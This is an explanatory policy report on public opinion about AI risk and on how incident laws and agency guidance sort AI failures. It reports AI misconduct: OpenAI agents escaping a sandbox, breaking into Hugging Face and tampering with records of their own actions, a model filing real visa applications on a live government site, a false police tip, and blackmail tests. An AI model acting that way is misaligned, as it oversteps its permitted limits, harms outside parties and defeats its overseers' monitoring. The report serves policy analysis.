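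In the same poll, 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned about human survival. So at least 13 percent supported the standards without sharing that concern. They may have had misuse or errors in mind, or no specific kind of failure.

### Offices, police forces and armies

Polls of this kind mostly ask about one policy at a time. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists in Sweden, instead used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

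Each person compared nine pairs of proposals on AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was meant either to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

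| Feature | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Technology firms instead of governments | −0.6 (not significant) | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| International instead of national rules | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The preference for safety was almost the same in all three settings. The method could have detected a larger difference, since it found effects ranging from about 1 point in China to 22 in the United Kingdom. This is good evidence that people's general preference for safety does not depend much on where AI is used.

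The setting (policing, warfare or the workplace) had little effect on whether people wanted safety and more effect on who they thought should provide it. People cared more about international rules for warfare than for the other two settings. They preferred governments to technology firms for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between them for the workplace.

However, a setting does not specify a type of failure. Before the workplace questions, participants read that AI could replace many jobs, which can happen even when a system works perfectly. The policing introduction mentioned bias, over-policing and privacy. The warfare introduction mentioned human responsibility, arms races and international law, and described weapons that could operate with little or no human oversight. Participants could have imagined any type of failure in the policing and warfare settings. The safety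 option did not specify a type either, since "AI harms" covers all of them.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people had a stronger preference for safety if they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, or if they thought its effects on society were unpredictable. These two beliefs were only weakly related, so they probably don't both just reflect general unease. But neither belief is about a particular type of failure. One person may call AI risky because criminals could use it, and another because nobody can be sure what a powerful system will do.

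### What happens when people read about risks?

In an American experiment in May 2024, participants read a mock news article about either AI's benefits or its risks before answering questions about policy, while a control group read only a short definition of AI. The risk article raised the importance people placed on federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points on a 7-point scale, and lowered their support for developing AI by about three times as much. The benefit article raised support for development but did not significantly change views on regulation.

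The risk article covered serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and children who never learn to write. It resembled merged coverage, so the experiment shows that such coverage can raise support for regulation a little. But because its readers saw all the risks together, the experiment cannot show which ones mattered, as the researchers acknowledged. They also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read.

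Another experiment used only messages about AI's effects on the environment. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies to help people adopt AI. If bad news about energy use can increase support for regulation without describing a failure, a story about AI going wrong may not need to specify a type of failure to have the same effect.

Merging catastrophe with everyday failures could reduce support for policies against scams or biased software if fear of catastrophe crowded out concern about everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such crowding out. They measured concern, not support for policies, but people who still worry about scams have no obvious reason to stop wanting rules against them.

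### Which messages make people act?

Many people who say in a survey that they support a policy never act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar. The team, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, wanted to find out how to build public pressure for AI regulation.

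The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method prevents people from rating every message highly. But the scores are relative, so a message at the bottom could still persuade people if they saw it by itself.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms people can relate to their own lives.

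This does not mean that people care more about reliability failures than about misalignment. People can lose jobs to AI without any failure. A chatbot that harms a child could be unreliable, or it could be good at something its makers should not have wanted, such as keeping a lonely teenager talking. The themes also differ in how close, familiar and emotional they are, as well as in what has gone wrong.

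The most useful comparison here is between messages about weapons of mass destruction and messages about existential risk. Both involve mass deaths, but weapons usually suggest misuse, while existential risk more often suggests AI that escapes human control. The weapons messages did better, which fits the Quinnipiac finding that people worry more about what other people will do with AI. However, extinction is also worse than even a very deadly attack, and it may seem less believable. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the international security situation at the time probably raised the scores for the weapons messages.

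People's urge to act may not match their behaviour either. Jobs was the highest-scoring theme in a test of political messages, and people in the team's focus groups cared deeply about it. But they seldom connected their own employment to politics, and many thought it was their responsibility to retrain.

### The focus groups that heard about Hugging Face

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the findings but does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants. It calls the case for guardrails "compelling" and the arguments in the opposing script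 "weak", so its intended readers probably wanted to win support for regulation.

Participants heard about six policies:

- Department of Energy tests of AI systems for risks;
- a duty on AI companies to report incidents;
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centres.

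In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, people supported these policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This is the most direct evidence that people can want safety rules without sharing the fears of the people who propose them. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of the specific measures, which may help explain why pollsters get different answers to general and specific questions.

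The first script was less successful at making catastrophe believable. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that dangers participants had dismissed as speculation now seemed real to them.

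The story probably affected people, but comparing the rounds cannot show by how much, because the firm changed several things at once. It removed three well-known businessmen, whom some conservatives may have distrusted. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also began to admit that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the message easier to accept.

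The news had also changed between the rounds, because the AI Security Institute reported its own incident on 4 August. In small groups, one talkative participant can also influence everyone else. A controlled test would have randomly assigned people, in the same week, to scripts that were identical except for the passage about Hugging Face. Any difference between the groups would then have been due to either that passage or chance.

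Even a perfect test of these scripts would not have separated the types of failure. After the break-in, the second script described three future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself. The first two are misuse, but the break-in was an example of misalignment, because nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If the story made all three dangers more believable, as Engagious implies, then participants treated misalignment as evidence for misuse as well. Psychologists have yet to properly test whether people generalise from one type of failure to another in this way. But Engagious does not give separate results for each danger, so the story may have mainly made the third more believable.

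Engagious also does not report that the story raised support for the six policies. Participants in the first round already backed them, so there may have been little room for an increase. The story seems to have changed people's fears more than their views on what the government should do.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in, which also matters for interpreting the autumn polls. People who don't follow AI can hardly notice a story that gets heavy coverage among those who do. If few Americans knew about the break-in three or four weeks after OpenAI's admission, a small change in national opinion would be unsurprising, even if the story strongly affected those who heard it.

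### Broad support or blunt questions?

Policy support seems to depend very little on the type of failure. This may be because support is so broad that the type does not matter, or because the questions are too vague to show that it does.

The first explanation fits general support for regulating AI well. People want AI to be safe in offices, police forces and armies whether or not they fear a catastrophe, and negative messages about its electricity use can increase their support for regulation. Navigator Research found that even heavy users of AI wanted more regulation. Merged coverage can hardly have created all this support, since people also cite concerns unrelated to AI going rogue, such as jobs and privacy.

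It works less well for the choice between particular rules. When 89 percent of people support a policy, a change in what they fear can add little to the total, but it could still change which of several popular policies they would put first. Most of the polls did not ask people which policy that would be, and they seldom mentioned drawbacks such as higher prices or delays to useful products.

Some evidence suggests that the type of danger matters when people choose between remedies. In the Engagious groups, conservatives were more concerned than liberals that China might get hold of advanced chips and use them against the United States. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI, the widest gap between the parties on any measure. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Trump voters were among those who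 responded most to messages about weapons of mass destruction. People who picture a foreign enemy misusing AI may therefore be more likely to support export controls. But Republicans could also favour these controls because of their general views on China, whatever they think about AI.

People's ideas of what AI is may also affect which policies they support. Before an experiment described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants defined AI as computation and others as a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective definitions the institute tested made people focus less on sentience. Two voters who both support "AI safety standards" could be imagining very different machines, and a one-sentence definition at the start of a survey might bring their ideas closer together.

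None of the polls, framing experiments or message tests described here varies the type of failure while keeping its severity fixed. Carro and Lagnado's bank experiment came close, but they asked participants whom to blame, not which policies they supported. A similar study of policy could use the imaginary company whose customer database disappears. All participants would read about the same loss, but different groups would be told it was caused by a mistake, an intruder or an agent trying to silence its alerts. They would then divide a fixed budget among remedies such as accuracy tests, better login security and limits on what agents may do, so they could not simply support everything.

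Pollsters could also improve their existing questions by asking about one kind of failure at a time. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) have already asked this way about AI hallucinations, in a survey of 2,519 Americans. The AI Policy Institute could give half of the voters it surveys a version of the standards option that mentions only bioweapons, and the other half a version that mentions only AI evading human control. If 78 percent of each half still chose standards, the first explanation would look much stronger.

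## When does merging the types lead to the wrong policy?

Merging different kinds of AI failure becomes a policy problem when people who are worried about one kind end up with the remedy for another. A measure that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another, and lawmakers have to choose which measures to pass first, though poll respondents can support all of them at once.

### Matching policies to failures

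| Policy | Failure it mainly addresses | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Reliability failure | Testers can find errors by setting tasks whose correct answers they already know |
| Product liability | Reliability failure | A company that must pay for harm from a defective product has a reason to find the defects first |
| Access limits | Misuse | Criminals cannot use a dangerous capability they cannot get |
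| Misuse filters | Misuse | Software can refuse harmful requests or block harmful answers |
| Alignment tests | Misalignment | Testers can leave a forbidden shortcut open and see whether the system takes it |
| Containment rules and shutdown requirements | Misalignment | Operators can restrict or stop a system even if they do not know what it is aiming at |
| Incident reporting | All three | Officials learn about failures that nobody predicted |
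| Independent evaluation | All three | Outsiders can look for errors, dangerous capabilities and unwanted aims, and have less reason to play them down |

Hoffmann draws a similar conclusion from incident records, warning that "a one-size-fits-all approach to harm prevention will fall short". Security practices can reduce misuse and attacks, but they would not have given the Starbucks staff predictable hours. Performance standards can reduce errors without stopping the person who supervises the system from going along with those that remain.

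Hoffmann's example of failed supervision is a voice-recognition program that a testing company used to detect cheating in an English exam for British visas. Over three years the program flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. A law requiring human review would have changed nothing because the company already had it.

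A policy can also have drawbacks when it does match the failure. Hoffmann describes a trade-off with misuse filters. A model has no access to the reason someone wants an email written, so a filter that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably make it worse at writing ordinary ones too.

### Two mismatches

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a drug. A shutdown requirement would ensure the company could turn the chatbot off, but the chatbot was never resisting shutdown. The problem is that nobody knows the advice is wrong until it has hurt someone. Turning the chatbot off then would protect later patients, but users would also lose all its correct answers. Tests on medical questions could have found the error before release, and liability would give the company a reason to run them.

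The Arkansas home-care cuts, which Longoni and colleagues adapted for their experiment, show that an off switch is little help against an error nobody has noticed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann reports that it miscalculated care for more than 19 percent of the people in the programme. The state could have stopped using the algorithm at any time, but despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures in which a person reviews the decision, so that patients do not need a court case to expose a mistake.

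A misuse filter fails in the opposite case, when an agent uses a harmful method to carry out a harmless request. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

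The useful safeguard was to keep the model off the live site. Filtering requests would have blocked nothing, since the testers asked only for a completed practice form, and an output filter would have been checking a partly completed visa form, which is roughly what they wanted. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), recommends giving agents a strict list of permitted destinations and routing their traffic through a monitored gateway.

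Hoefer does not say whether the model knew that the site was live. The failure was misalignment if the model knew, and a mistake if it took the real form for another practice copy. The list of permitted destinations would have prevented it in either case.

Misuse filters can sometimes catch a misaligned agent, because some methods look harmful whatever the goal. An agent that exploits a software flaw is doing what a hacking filter is meant to stop, but OpenAI had switched its filters off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Misuse filters also slowed Hugging Face's response to the misaligned agent. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate the intrusion with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their safeguards blocked the work. Investigators have to show a model real attack code, and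 a filter cannot distinguish that from launching an attack. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

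The text, which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

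A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

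The law's opening findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give loss of control as an example. Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" in the same broad sense. The law's binding definitions are much narrower and leave out most reliability failures. If a chatbot's wrong medical advice killed 60 people, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because an unintended error is not murder and the chatbot did not evade anyone's control.

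Much misuse also falls outside SB 53. The thieves who robbed Binance took about $6.3 billion, far above the law's threshold, but the theft would probably not qualify because people directed it, even if the AI tool they hijacked ran on a model the law covers.

Bailey writes that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered a report under the laws of California, Illinois or New York. In California, the reason seems to be the scale of the harm more than the type of failure, since nobody died and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is the only one that might apply, and a lawyer could argue it either way. Bailey wrote in July 2026, before outside investigators had described how the agents tampered with records of their own actions. This tampering looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception.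 But the investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The public will learn little about how California settles such questions. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is only required to publish anonymised, combined information each year.

In their federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA instead use the term "control incident" for a serious case in which an agent's "uninstructed" actions, meaning ones nobody told it to take, break the limits its operator set on the task or weaken human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If an attacker directed the agent, for example by prompt injection, the agencies count its actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents,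 which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data, though one event can be both.

This definition separates misuse from other failures more cleanly than most news coverage does, but it doesn't separate misalignment from mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it confused two names has also taken an uninstructed action, and the definition would cover it if the deletion broke a limit its operator had set.

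| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong advice kills one patient | Probably not | Probably not |
| Thieves use Binance's AI tool to steal $6.3 billion | Probably not | No, because attackers directed it |
| A model under test files real visa applications | No | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Not according to Bailey, but arguable | Yes |

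The answers in the table are interpretations of the definitions and are not authoritative. Under these interpretations, neither definition covers the fatal medical advice, which is the most ordinary of the four failures.

The EU's AI Act would be more likely to cover it. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, regardless of anyone's intentions. The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes including death, serious damage to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. A fatal dose recommendation would qualify if the reporting duty applied to the chatbot, but the visa applications probably would not. The EU is phasing in the Act's duties over several years.

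### When officials speak more loosely than their guidance

A week before the agencies published their definition, the White House issued a much vaguer demand. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls disclosure "not optional" but does not define an incident or specify a penalty for failing to disclose one.

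In response to Anthropic's report, the task force called the visa applications and other incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" suggests that someone meant to deceive. A State Department official said that no one had compromised or hacked the department's systems at any time, but the headline on the Axios story referred to "breaches".

The press then made both documents sound narrower than they were. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, wrote that companies had to report "rogue behavior", a phrase that does not appear in the task force's statement. Someone who read only that article might think companies did not have to report an ordinary error or a theft. Townsend (2026) covered the agencies' guidance under the headline *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, although the guidance's definition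 of a control incident would also include an agent that had made a bad mistake.

### Consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on AI incidents without deciding which kind of failure they were, because it asks whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. On 14 October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later in October, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

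The request for marketing materials fits this approach. The FTC could pursue a company for deception if it misled customers about how accurate its chatbot is, how well its filters stop criminals, or how securely it tests new models. On the day the demands went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

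But the Hugging Face break-in is an awkward fit for the FTC. Hugging Face was the victim of a test, not a consumer complaining about a product, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The FTC might have to show that OpenAI had made false promises about its safeguards, which is a different question from whether OpenAI should have run the test without its usual monitors. A company that had promised nothing might be harder to pursue, however careless it had been. The agency also investigates after the event, so it can only deter later failures.

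### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in response to the fear of losing control of AI. Congress has not passed it. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they describe machines "humans cannot control" and write that "Nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about big technology companies. They also referred to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

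Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban developing or deploying an AI system based on what it can do, not how it has failed. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

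Part of this fits the Hugging Face case well. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors' examples of these are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. But several of the causes OpenAI acknowledged, such as impossible tasks and the lack of its usual monitoring, were faults in how it ran a test. A rule on testing could have dealt with them without stopping development. The sponsors could reply that even better test environments will fail to contain far more capable systems. If so, a ban addresses the larger danger, even though a narrower rule would have been enough in July.

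A ban on superintelligence would do little for a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot already on sale, unless the new agency also wrote rules for such products. A story about a chatbot's mistake is therefore a poor reason to support the bill, though this doesn't weaken the case for the bill as a measure against loss of control.

The term "super intelligence" adds to the confusion. The Trump administration's guidance uses it for systems that companies are training and testing now, while Sanders and Casar mean machines that match or exceed human ability in every area. A voter who hears that the government is managing super intelligence and that Sanders wants to ban it could reasonably assume that both involve the same systems.

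### The case for grouping

There is good evidence that different failures can share causes and safeguards. For example, limiting an agent's permissions would have saved the imaginary company's database whatever caused the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* finds a shared cause in Anthropic's incidents, attributing them more to the settings where companies deliberately run models without safeguards than to the models themselves. Anthropic now makes outside testers meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards, which should help whether an agent is confused or disobedient.

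The same Anthropic report also identified two faults in the models' reasoning, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. Better test sites would not remove either fault from a product that people use at home. Shared safeguards are therefore a reason to require containment for every kind of failure, but a weak reason to require nothing else.

There is also strong evidence that causes are often unknown at first. Hugging Face reported a criminal attack, and Bailey says that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. Binance took five days to explain its theft. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer writes that the company didn't detect it until late September. A reporting duty that depends on the type of failure can lengthen such delays. California's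 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so the developer first has to decide that it has one. The law does let the developer amend the report later.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that covers attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions together. People responding to any of these need to preserve evidence, share information and know who is in charge, and they can start before anyone has settled the cause. These shared needs are a good argument for a broad duty to report.

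Another argument is that broad rules don't require anyone to diagnose the failure. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if it was not careless, so an injured person would not have to prove what went on inside the model. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Strict liability spares victims some of the work of proof by design, but none of the evidence here tests the prediction that it would make AI safer.

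*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stronger policies. A government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits. The report says California must decide, among other things, how to triage incident information. To do that, officials have to separate the types of failure again. They can receive every kind of report through one form, but if each is labelled only "AI incident", they can't tell from the label whether to pay for accuracy tests or stronger containment.

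### What grouping can cost

A proposal in the US Senate is the clearest sign of misdirected effort. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted to make the developers and users of advanced AI liable for its "misuse", arguing that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by "rogue AI agents". If "misuse" has its usual meaning, a law worded this way could miss the attacks the senators had in mind, because nobody orders a rogue agent to attack. The senators may have meant something broader, or the loose wording may be Law360's, and drafters could fix the problem by adding a sentence about actions that nobody told the AI to take.

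The Trump administration's reported interest in banning open models raises a similar problem. A ban on all open models would not have covered the closed models that attacked Hugging Face, and it would have taken away the kind of tool the company used to investigate. These cases show how a policy can miss its target, but not that merged news coverage was the reason, since officials also hear from companies, campaigners and their own experts.

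Most evidence that separating failures helps comes from engineering. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue that identifying a specific act, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, lets them and others measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. They also say the company has made substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its earlier blackmail tests. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, and improvement on a known test may not carry over to new situations. Still, nobody could have measured that progress if the researchers had counted blackmail and invented citations as the same failure.

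Vague categories could do more harm if companies benefit from using them. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor may learn from an honest incident report exactly what a company knew and when. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies in November 2026 to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This could encourage companies to disclose near-misses and strange behaviour that outsiders would never discover. But if agencies defined "critical incident" broadly enough to include every kind of failure, a company might also report an ordinary product defect to reduce the penalty for it.

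The other feared harm is lost trust. If officials and journalists warn of a rogue AI and the cause proves to be a bug, people may ignore the next warning even if it is accurate. This is plausible, but none of the studies cited here tests it. The nearest result is from Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants were less likely to choose a parenting chatbot after seeing its stranger mistakes, but that result concerns trust in the chatbot rather than in the people who warn about chatbots.

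Trust could also suffer if officials reassure people too early, as a government would have done by repeating Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents, which the company later revised. Officials can reduce both risks by announcing what happened before they announce why. On the first day, they could have accurately said, "A model under test submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and we do not yet know whether it understood that the site was real." That statement would have remained true whatever investigators later found about the cause.
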